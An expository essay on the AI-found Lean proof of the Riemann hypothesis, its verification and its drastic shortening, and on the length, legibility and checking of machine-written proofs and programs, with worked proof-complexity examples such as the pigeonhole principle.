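The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6, …, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

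Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes the release as a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. There was no paper because Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and did not want to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code was no easier to read. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one file contained comments and that the code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library.

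Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, reports that the proof met all four conditions.

1. *The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it.* Alpöge proved the version in Mathlib, which experts had written and checked earlier. Errors here can be subtle. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns one anyway, and an early version of the statement did not exclude that point. If Lean's value had happened to be zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.
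2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Somewhere in 17 million lines, a changed definition could leave a theorem with the right name and the wrong meaning. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches it.
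4. *The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean.* Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the proof. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers also have a guarantee of their own, a formal proof that no invalid argument can get past them if set theory is sound.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published logs of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He gives the size of the exported proof as 62 gigabytes. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

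These programs are weak verifiers that could never have found the proof, yet they checked every step. A person who wants to rely on the result has to examine only the theorem statements and everything they depend on. These comprise 51,692 definitions and lemmas, compared with 1,468,418 for the whole proof, and they come from a library that many people already use. But somebody still has to read the statement, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*.

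### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to trim the original proof. One project found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools that the argument uses, including many well-established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything that the main theorems didn't use would have saved at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to Jay. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that a broader effort had cut the proof by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines, by November 26.

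By then Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, had published a complete rewrite with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines and its readable edition at about 300,000. Both prove five theorems with the same statements as the original. By November 26 six checking programs had accepted the compact edition. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer.

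Claude wrote all the code, with people giving direction and advice. Sernau has explained the method only briefly. The rewriters expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then organized the result into definitions again. This revealed simplifications that spanned multiple files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that removed the material on Vandiver's conjecture, an older problem in number theory.

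The original's 17 million lines are about 220 times the rewrite's 76,000 lines of code. That ratio is somewhat too high because it counts comments and blank lines in the original but not in the rewrite. Including them brings the rewrite to 112,827 lines and the ratio to about 154 to 1. Sernau compares about 15 million lines with 76,000, a ratio of about 197 to 1. By any of these counts, the theorems can be proved in less than 1% of the original's length.

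The readable edition has about four times as many lines as the compact one, whether one counts only code (300,000 to 76,000) or everything (477,927 to 112,827). This is a first estimate of how much longer the proof becomes when it is written for people instead of for brevity. It is not yet a length ratio in the sense used above, because that requires a stated verifier who can follow the longer version. No mathematician had read either edition in full when Sernau released them.

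The compact edition may not be the shortest possible. One programmer, working alone with GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, told Sernau that an independent rewrite was about 70% complete at 35,000 lines. If the rest grew at the same rate, the total would be 50,000 lines. That estimate is only a hint, because unfinished proofs often run into trouble near the end. The readable edition had stopped shrinking. Dehaye counted more than 2,000 further changes to it by November 27, but it still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and lemmas behind the final theorem had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks further progress needs a larger mathematical step rather than more tidying.

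Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill a little under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, using the ratio of lines to pages in the original. The estimate is rough because a shorter proof probably packs more into each line. People have written proofs of about that length, such as Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith's 2004 proof of a single case in the classification of finite simple groups, which took more than 1,200 pages.

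### What people understood a week later

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first uses several advanced areas of number theory to prove an upper bound on certain weighted counts of primes. The bound holds throughout ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$. The second step shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would contradict this bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the other side. The last two steps use well-understood methods, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

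Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a draft guide with the help of three AI systems. The second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality of the kind that the first step supplies and two other estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A number theorist could therefore read how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, but the complete argument for the inequality existed only in Lean.

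AI agents had also gone through the compact edition unit by unit, but no person had refereed their account. On November 24, three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration, partly to produce a human-readable proof. At the end of the month, Fukui concluded that mathematicians had certified the proof but not yet absorbed it.

### Measuring waste in AI-written proofs

A single theorem can't show whether machines usually write wasteful proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger sample of 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres reports. Its public library held 524 Lean projects and 26 million lines of code. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled a random sample of 96 projects, with about 36,000 theorems, and compared their proofs with Mathlib's.

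The main measure concerns how often a proof uses each intermediate claim. If a proof needs the same 20-step argument in three places, writing it out each time takes 60 steps. Proving it once as a named claim and citing it three times takes 24, which is 20 for the argument, one for naming the claim and three for the citations. If the proof uses the claim only once, naming and citing it adds two steps.

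For each proof, Aryal computed the size $S$ it would have if it contained no intermediate claims and repeated every argument in full. $A$ is its size with those of the author's claims that save space. $G$ is its size when a program names every repeated piece worth naming. The *realised share* is

$$\frac{\sum\log_2(S/A)}{\sum\log_2(S/G)},$$

with both sums taken over all the proofs in a collection. A share of 100% would mean that the authors' claims save as much as the program's. The table gives the share in per cent.

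| Collection | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73 | 86 |
| Two human research efforts | 61 | 82 |
| OpenAI's library | 31 | 55 |
| A sphere-packing proof by the AI system Gauss | 14 | 33 |

The second column matters because Lean has automatic procedures for proving routine facts, such as `omega` for statements about whole numbers. An author types one word, and the procedure writes a long certificate into the proof for the kernel to check. These certificates are very repetitive, and an author can't name a repeated piece inside one. OpenAI's proofs call such automation 21% of the time and Mathlib's 4%, so the gap in the first column partly reflects how often each uses automation. The smaller gap in the second column is better evidence of a difference in how people and machines organise a proof.

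Automation also accounts for most of the extra length. In the median project, a theorem takes 27 steps in OpenAI's library and 18.5 in Mathlib. The difference shrinks among proofs that call no automation, and OpenAI's proofs have no more to gain from their own intermediate claims than Mathlib's do. Theorems in the human research projects take 29 steps, so some of the difference arises because Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them. People who use automation can produce wasteful proofs too. Naming the pieces that a procedure repeats could shorten one Mathlib proof, that a particular 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1, from 561,653 steps to 21,052.

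AI-written proofs state many claims that don't shorten them, and this habit doesn't depend on the tools. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. *Lean Census* (2026), which analyses AI-generated Lean code, supports this finding, with an average of 0.21 claims per proof in Mathlib and 0.89 in a newer library called Tau Ceti. However, a claim that saves no space may still help a reader by stating an intermediate result.

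This waste is small compared with what Sernau removed. Aryal's averages imply that deleting every useless claim and naming every repeated piece would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by only about 10%. The measure counts exact repeats within a single proof. It misses arguments that recur in different files, similar lemmas that one general lemma could replace, and detours that a better idea would avoid. Sernau's account of the rewrite suggests that much of the reduction came from savings across files and new arguments.

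Machines also leave much of their work unshared between proofs when the mathematics is already known. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had produced, largely on its own, in eleven days. The proof has about 13 million lines, including 29,511 theorems and some 533,000 supporting lemmas, each local to one proof file. The two papers that completed the original proof in 1995 take up about 130 pages, but they rely on a large literature that the Lean version had to prove starting from Mathlib, so the comparison exaggerates the waste. Still, a lemma local to one file can't be reused in another, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

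### Tools that shorten proofs

Developers have built programs that shorten machine-found proofs. These programs can try drastic changes because Lean rejects any that break the proof. *LeanPolish* (2026) makes small local edits. It removed 19.7% of the text from one set of AI-written proofs and 6.1% from another, but almost nothing from Mathlib. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), a language model proposes whole new proofs as well as edits, a second program tries fine-grained changes, and Lean measures every candidate.

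Tools seem to shorten proofs more when they are allowed to change more. LeanPolish's local edits cut length by up to a fifth, while Sernau's rewrite of a whole development cut it by more than 99%. These figures come from different collections, and the original Riemann proof was exceptionally long, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, the length of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to the length the theorem needs. Mathematicians know no practical way to find the shortest proof in general.

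A short proof is not necessarily legible, as with Kim and Lee's shortened translations. A line consisting only of `omega` is as short as possible but shows none of the arithmetic. *Par for the Proof* optimises proofs for length, checking time and compatibility with other versions of Lean, but not for legibility. The Riemann rewrite's developers evidently saw the difference between brevity and legibility, since they published two editions.

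### Does an unread proof add knowledge?

Fukui summarises an objection to machine-checked proofs that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it in other work. A formal derivation that nobody reads goes through none of this, so they concluded that formal verification could never do for computer programs what proofs do for mathematics. By this argument, the 17 million unread lines in Alpöge's release give mathematicians little reason to believe the theorem and teach them almost nothing.

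The first half of the objection is less convincing than it once was. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, the referees spent years on it and reportedly said they were only 99% certain. A formal proof removed the remaining doubt in 2014. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading geometer, found an error in a key lemma of one of his own papers years after it appeared. Readable prose doesn't guarantee careful checking either. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

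Fukui thinks the three critics were right that acceptance is a social process but wrong about where that process would happen. People wrote and corrected the formal definition years before the proof existed, and dozens of them repeated the checks when it appeared.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer. An unread proof does add some knowledge, because people can use a theorem without knowing why it holds. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. With a later bound by Eric Bach, the test takes about 26,500 rounds for a fifty-digit number, and it doesn't require factoring the number one below it. Mathematicians already have other guaranteed tests, and an unread proof of the hypothesis would let people rely on this one too. But they couldn't apply the proof's method to the next problem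 without understanding it. Fukui calls this gap an "understanding debt". In 1994 William Thurston argued that mathematicians value proofs mainly for the understanding they bring.

A defender of unread proofs can reply that readable versions are becoming quick to produce. Sernau's readable edition, with documentation and a guide to its structure, took five days. Rubinstein's guide grew from 164 pages to 265 overnight. If machines can produce a readable version on request, it matters less that the first version was unreadable. AI-assisted proofs also do not have to come out before anyone has read them. Alpöge also contributed to AI-assisted work on fluid equations that came out on the same day, and Tao ranked the three results by how well their discoverers had digested them. One had a readable proof, one had a readable but incomplete proof, and the Riemann hypothesis had only Lean code.

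This reply shows that readable versions are available, but people still have to read them. Reading a 1,300-page proof takes months or years, and explaining another person's theorem earns less credit than proving a new one. In September, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that mathematicians had begun to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Once they have secured the claim, they have less reason to hurry with the explanation.

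A formal check can also reduce what people need to read. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a paper arguing that no 3-by-3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof but found no error, and suggested formalising it in Lean. Most of the proof passed the check, but for the last step Fukui had to state a separate claim that the sixty-page manuscript had never proved. The manuscript had relied on the assumption that a polynomial that is not the square of another polynomial never takes square values. This is false, since $t^2+1$ is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, which is a square, when $t=0$. Anyone who wants to complete the argument can now start from the unproved claim without reading the whole manuscript first.

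### Readable text that differs from the checked proof

A readable version of a proof may not describe the proof that the machine checked. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came with a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in a preprint that Aryal and Torres both discuss. For one estimate, the written proof requires four additional derivatives, but the Lean result it cites uses five. They also found differences in an estimate about pressure. They argued that a successful check in Lean may be no evidence for a written proof that doesn't match it, but they did not claim that these differences made the written argument wrong.

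The theorem is not in doubt, because its Lean proof does not depend on the paper's argument. But people who learn the method from the paper may build on the four-derivative estimate thinking that Lean has checked it, when the Lean proof does not include that step. Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's library have Lean versions, so readers also have to find out which papers have any formal check.

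A reader can avoid the problem by checking every step of the written proof, but then the Lean version is only a second check. Most readers will want to skim the written proof and rely on the Lean version for the details, which works only if the two agree.

In the readable edition of the Riemann proof, the code that people read is the code that Lean checks, but Lean ignores the comments. About 178,000 of the edition's 478,000 lines are comments or blank, and Claude wrote the comments too. A mathematician who reads only the explanation above a lemma is trusting Claude's summary of it. Rubinstein's guide is entirely prose, but it lists the inputs it takes from the Lean code and gives a number to each hypothesis it leaves unproved, so a reader can see exactly where the written argument stops.

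## Do some truths have no short proof that a weak verifier can check?

The rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a machine's first proof can be far longer than necessary. For some theorems, though, mathematicians have proved a minimum proof length, which holds only for a particular set of rules. If the verifier accepts one more rule or concept, a proof too long to store anywhere can shrink to a page.

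### Four pigeons and three holes

Four pigeons can't occupy three holes unless two of them share a hole, by the *pigeonhole principle*. A person can see this by counting, but some simple verifiers can't count and only handle statements such as "pigeon 1 is in hole 2", combined using "or" and "not". To convince such a verifier, a solver assumes that no two pigeons share a hole and derives a contradiction. The solver starts from 22 assumptions. Four each put one pigeon in hole 1, 2 or 3, and the other 18 each forbid one pair of pigeons from sharing a particular hole.

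*Resolution* is a proof system with a single rule: from "A or B" and "not A, or C", conclude "B or C". Two uses of it show that pigeons 1 and 2 don't both fit in hole 1:

1. Pigeon 1 is in hole 1, 2 or 3, and pigeons 1 and 2 aren't both in hole 1. So pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or 3, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1.
2. Pigeon 2 is in hole 1, 2 or 3. So at least one of the two pigeons is in hole 2 or 3.

The same steps work for holes 2 and 3. From these results, the solver can show that pigeons 1, 2 and 3 don't fit in any two of the holes. Whichever hole pigeon 4 takes, the other three would have to fit in the remaining two holes, which is a contradiction.

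This proof makes one claim for each set of holes. Three holes have eight sets, including the empty one, but 99 holes have 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Many of the claims differ only in numbering, but resolution cannot state a claim about "any two holes" and prove it once. *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proved that every resolution proof of the principle becomes exponentially long as the number of pigeons grows. *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs* (Cook and Pitassi, 1990) recounts how others extended Haken's method to prove further exponential bounds.

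### A new definition makes the proof short

In 1976 the computer scientist Stephen Cook published *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. Extended resolution adds one rule to resolution, which lets the solver name a combination of earlier statements.

Cook's idea is to turn the problem into a smaller one. Suppose four pigeons had three holes without sharing. Remove pigeon 4 and close hole 3. If one of the other pigeons was in hole 3, move it to the hole that pigeon 4 left. Now three pigeons have two holes without sharing. Doing this again leaves two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is impossible. If $p_{ij}$ means that pigeon $i$ is in hole $j$, the definition for the first move is

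$$q_{ij} \;=\; p_{ij}\ \text{ or }\ (p_{i3}\text{ and }p_{4j}).$$

Cook's proof for four pigeons needs eight such definitions, six for the first move and two for the second. For a hundred pigeons, it needs 323,400. The number of steps in the proof grows with the fourth power of the number of pigeons, $n$. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) gives a shorter proof with about $2.5n^3$ steps, or 2.5 million for a hundred pigeons.

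The new names add no assumptions, because a verifier who doubts them can replace each $q_{ij}$ with its definition. But each definition mentions three statements from the previous round, so after the 98 rounds needed for a hundred pigeons, the last statement written out in full would contain 3⁹⁸ original statements, about 6 × 10⁴⁶.

Other concepts also allow short proofs. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives short proofs that need no new names, if each line may be a more complicated formula. *Cutting Planes and other proof systems* (Hirsch, 2026) describes a system that works with inequalities, where the proof is close to what a person would say. Four pigeons take at least one place each, so they need at least four places, but three holes offer at most one place each, so there are at most three.

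A solver can also miss a short proof that its verifier would accept. *SAT solvers* are programs that look for a way to make a list of such statements all true, or prove that there is none. Grosof and colleagues note that two of the best, CaDiCaL and Kissat, essentially search only for resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. They therefore need exponential time, even though their proof format allows Cook's definitions.

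### What lemmas save

Proving a repeated argument once, as a *lemma*, shortens a proof far more when lemmas build on one another. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas, each citing the previous one twice. Without them, the proof would have to repeat the first lemma's argument 2²⁹ times, about 537 million. The increase can be much larger in *first-order logic*, where statements can cover all numbers but not all sets of numbers. A lemma can apply to every number, including numbers constructed using other lemmas. Removing the lemmas can turn a short proof into one whose length is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, with a height that depends on the original proof.

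The logician George Boolos used this kind of growth in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out the example. Three axioms define a function:

$$f(x,1)=2,\qquad f(1,y+1)=f(1,y)+2,\qquad f(x+1,y+1)=f(x,\,f(x+1,y)).$$

By two more axioms, 1 has some property D, and whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has D.

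The first row of values, $f(1,y)$, is $2y$, and the second is $2^y$. The third row begins 2, 4, 16, 65,536. In the fourth, $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos, and $f(5,5)$ is vastly larger. Without lemmas, a first-order proof has to go from 1 to $f(5,5)$ one number at a time, and Boolos showed that it needs roughly $f(5,5)$ steps. First-order lemmas can't shorten the proof enough to fit in the universe. If they could, removing them would give a lemma-free proof with far fewer than $f(5,5)$ steps, which is impossible.

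*Second-order logic* can also make statements about all sets. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, along with any number, the next one. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every inductive set. The short proof then goes as follows:

1. If $y$ is reachable, so is $f(1,y)$, because the first row starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
2. If row $x$ turns reachable numbers into reachable numbers, so does row $x+1$. It also starts at 2, and each later value comes from applying row $x$ to the value before.
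3. Using step 2 four times gives the same result for row 5. Since 5 is reachable, $f(5,5)$ is reachable.
4. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, so $f(5,5)$ is one of them.

Boolos's formal version takes about a page. Benzmüller and colleagues found that automatic provers couldn't solve the problem unaided in 2022. One prover had lacked the right concept rather than time, because when the researchers supplied a definition much like "reachable", it found the lemmas by itself and finished in a few milliseconds.

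Kurt Gödel announced the general result, now called the *speed-up theorem*, in 1936. However fast a computable function $F$ grows, some theorems have a proof of length $k$ in a stronger logic but none shorter than $F(k)$ in a weaker one. Adding one axiom can have a similar effect. Let S be a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "G has no proof from S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had such a proof, then S would also prove that the proof exists. That would refute G and make S inconsistent. G is therefore true, and its shortest proof from S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. But a verifier that also accepts the axiom that S is consistent can check a formal version of this argument, which takes only a few pages.

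Logicians built both G and Boolos's inference to have long proofs, so these examples don't show how common such cases are in ordinary mathematics. Shortening their proofs also requires the verifier to assume more than Cook's definitions do. Anyone can eliminate Cook's names, at least in principle, but the consistency of S is a new assumption that might be false. Second-order logic likewise assumes that certain sets exist. A verifier that accepts a stronger principle to get a shorter proof therefore risks relying on a false assumption.

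### Two hundred terabytes

Large searches produce very long proofs without any such construction. One example involves Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether the numbers from 1 to $n$ can be split into two parts so that neither contains a whole triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found a split that works for $n$ = 7,824, which a computer can check in a second. They also proved that none of the roughly 10²³⁵⁵ possible splits works for $n$ = 7,825. To do this, they divided the problem into a million cases, which took 800 processor cores about two days. The proof was almost 200 terabytes long, and they described such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

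A simple program can still check it. The program tests most lines by assuming that the line is false and following the forced consequences until two of them contradict each other. The same method shows that the numbers 1 to 5 can't be split into two parts, A and B, so that neither part contains two numbers and their sum, where the two numbers may be equal. If A is the part containing 1, then 2 must go in B because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must go in A because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must go in B because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't go in A, because 1 + 4 = 5, or in B, because 2 + 3 = 5.

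*Schur Number Five* (2017) proves that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be split into five parts so that no part contains a solution to a + b = c, but the numbers from 1 to 161 can't. With five parts instead of the two in the Pythagorean triples problem, few choices are forced early, so the search branches into a huge number of cases. The proof is over two petabytes long, ten times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), checking it took about 36 years of processor time.

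A weaker checker needs a longer proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that was formally proved correct. To keep it simple, its developers had each line of a proof name the earlier lines it depends on, so that the checker wouldn't have to search for them. This made a reconstructed version of the Pythagorean proof 2.2 times as long, increasing it from 175 terabytes to 389. The increase was modest because the checker already had every concept it needed. The checker went through the longer proof in 2,608 days of processor time, using at most 67 megabytes of memory.

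Some search proofs are much longer than they need to be. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) settled a question about tiling seven-dimensional space with cubes. Its proof files took up 224 gigabytes, but the checker used only about a tenth of the steps, so 20 gigabytes would probably have been enough. No substantially shorter proof of the Pythagorean result seems to have appeared. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file, but a computer has to rebuild the full proof from it before checking that proof.

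People also questioned whether a proof like this means anything. Heule and Kullmann (2017) replied in *The Science of Brute Force* that such proofs are useful for checking the safety of real systems. There may be no short reason why 7,825 is the limit, or there may be one that nobody has found, perhaps because it depends on a definition nobody has thought of.

### What nobody has proved

Heule and colleagues' proof format is about as powerful as extended resolution. No one has proved a strong minimum length for proofs in that system, so a 200-terabyte proof shows only that one search found nothing shorter. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) lists the classical systems in which some truths are known to need exponentially long proofs. They include a system that works with inequalities, a standard logic without lemmas, resolution, and systems that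 limit how deeply "and" and "or" can alternate within a line. The problem remains open for *Frege systems*, which are ordinary textbook logic for "and", "or" and "not", and for *Extended Frege*, which adds definitions and is as strong as extended resolution.

AI systems solved several famous problems in neighbouring areas in 2026, but not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science released by early October, and none proves a minimum proof length for Frege systems. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026), from later that month, is a step towards an easier case, in which lines may also count remainders but can't be deeply nested. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed that case as open on December 5, along with Frege and Extended Frege.

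A more ambitious goal is to show that no proof system has short proofs of every true statement in this simple logic. That would prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. P ≠ NP was still unproved on November 24, when Aaronson (2026) put the chance that it is true at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

One 2026 result does limit how bad things can get. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a basic problem for SAT solvers, with $n$ unknowns and at most three per statement, takes at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refute it, with a running time of

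$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

When a problem has no solution, a record of the algorithm's run proves this to any verifier that accepts the theorem that the algorithm works. So no family of these problems needs proofs of length $2^{\varepsilon n}$ in every proof system, although some families need that length in resolution. The saving is purely theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ unknowns and statements.

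Gödel's work also limits what can be proved about minimum proof lengths in very strong systems. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) explains that if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, it can't prove even a slightly superlinear minimum for proof length in the proof system based on ZFC itself. Contradictory axioms would give short proofs of everything, so such a minimum would imply that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove. Complexity theorists avoid this by assuming that the system they study is sound.

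### More time or more concepts?

The pigeonhole principle shows how much a concept can help a verifier compared with extra time. The table gives the largest number of pigeons for which a verifier can check the proof, both with the resolution proof above and with the $2.5n^3$ proof that uses definitions. It counts each claim in the resolution proof as one statement, which favors resolution.

| Statements the verifier can check | Pigeons, by resolution | Pigeons, with new definitions |
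|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | about 70 |
| 1 billion | 30 | about 740 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | about 7,400 |

Giving a verifier limited to resolution a thousand times as much time lets it check the pigeonhole principle for ten more pigeons. With a budget of a billion statements, learning one new rule lets it check the principle for about 700 more. The verifier learns the rule only once and can then use it on other problems, as with the number theory behind the fifty-digit prime.

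But someone has to find the right concept first, and a rule that shortens proofs of the pigeonhole principle may not help with Pythagorean triples. Until then, a verifier can check every step of the Pythagorean triples proof only if it has time to read hundreds of terabytes. With a small risk of error, it can instead check random samples of a specially rewritten proof.

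## Can people follow the programs that machines write?

Knowing common patterns helps people read programs, much as one new definition helped the verifier in the pigeonhole example more than having a thousand times as much time. A programmer who knows the patterns can take in a dozen lines at a glance, while a beginner has to work through them one by one. Programs written by machines can be hard even for experts to follow. Some are only a few lines long but depend on a trick that nobody had seen before. Others consist of ordinary code but run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Developers can sometimes avoid reading the code by having a proof assistant check that it meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, but then they have to read the specification.

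### Reading by pattern

*Abstraction and Comprehension Continued* (2018) discusses a short piece of code that adds an item to a list only if it isn't there already. The code takes at least twelve operations, but an experienced programmer sees at once that it means "keep unique values". A novice can follow every operation and still not see what they do together, so writing out the steps in more detail doesn't help.

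In 1984 Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich gave novice and advanced programmers short programs with a line missing and asked them to fill in the line. Some versions followed the usual programming conventions and others broke them. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on the conventional versions, but lost most of that advantage on the unconventional ones.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests judging how hard a program or proof is to understand partly by its size relative to a shared library of known definitions. The idea builds on Letovsky's doctoral thesis from the 1980s, in which a computer looked for known patterns in a program and replaced each with a single name. An expert reading a 1,200-line program made up of 100 familiar twelve-line patterns has 100 things to take in. A program of the same length with no familiar patterns may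 have 1,200, so it could take twelve times as much effort to read.

### A missing instruction

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system, builds programs one processor instruction at a time. Its reward depends on whether the program gives the right output on test inputs and on how short or fast the program is. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) report that it found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The routine is now part of a widely used C++ library.

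The saving comes near the end of the routine. By then, an earlier step has put the second and third numbers in order, so the numbers are A, B and C, with B ≤ C. The human version continues roughly as follows:

1. Put the larger of A and C in third place, and call the smaller one S.
2. Copy S into first place, which until now has held A.
3. If B ≤ S, put B in first place and S in second. Otherwise, leave B in second place.

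AlphaDev's version leaves out step 2. The copy matters only when S is smaller than B, because otherwise step 3 overwrites it. But if S is smaller than B, it is also smaller than C, so S must be A, which is already in first place.

A programmer can follow this argument in a minute once someone points out that B ≤ C. Without that fact, the shorter version looks wrong. The same steps would fail in a program that didn't guarantee B ≤ C. Given 3, 2, 1, they would return 3, 2, 3 and lose the 1.

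Anyone can also check the routine without following the argument. It only compares and copies numbers, so its behaviour depends on the order of the inputs, not their size. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541, so a computer can test every case. The tests need to include ties because if step 3 used "B < S" instead of "B ≤ S", the shorter version would still pass all six tests with three different numbers but would turn 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The human version would still work after the same change, because its extra copy already puts the right number in first place.

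A larger saving also has a simple explanation. To sort up to four numbers, the human program checks how many there are, then calls a separate routine for that length. When there are more than two, AlphaDev's program sorts the first three, then uses a simplified routine to fit in the fourth if there is one. This takes 37 instructions instead of 66.

People have had less success explaining a result from AlphaEvolve, a later system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A computer can verify the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing 4,096 coefficients. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon used a symmetry of matrix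 multiplication to convert the method into a version that needs only ordinary fractions. Their version was more useful and showed that complex numbers weren't essential, but it didn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic and used Claude to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. By July the Rust version had about 780,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,600 hours, or 65 working weeks, to read it.

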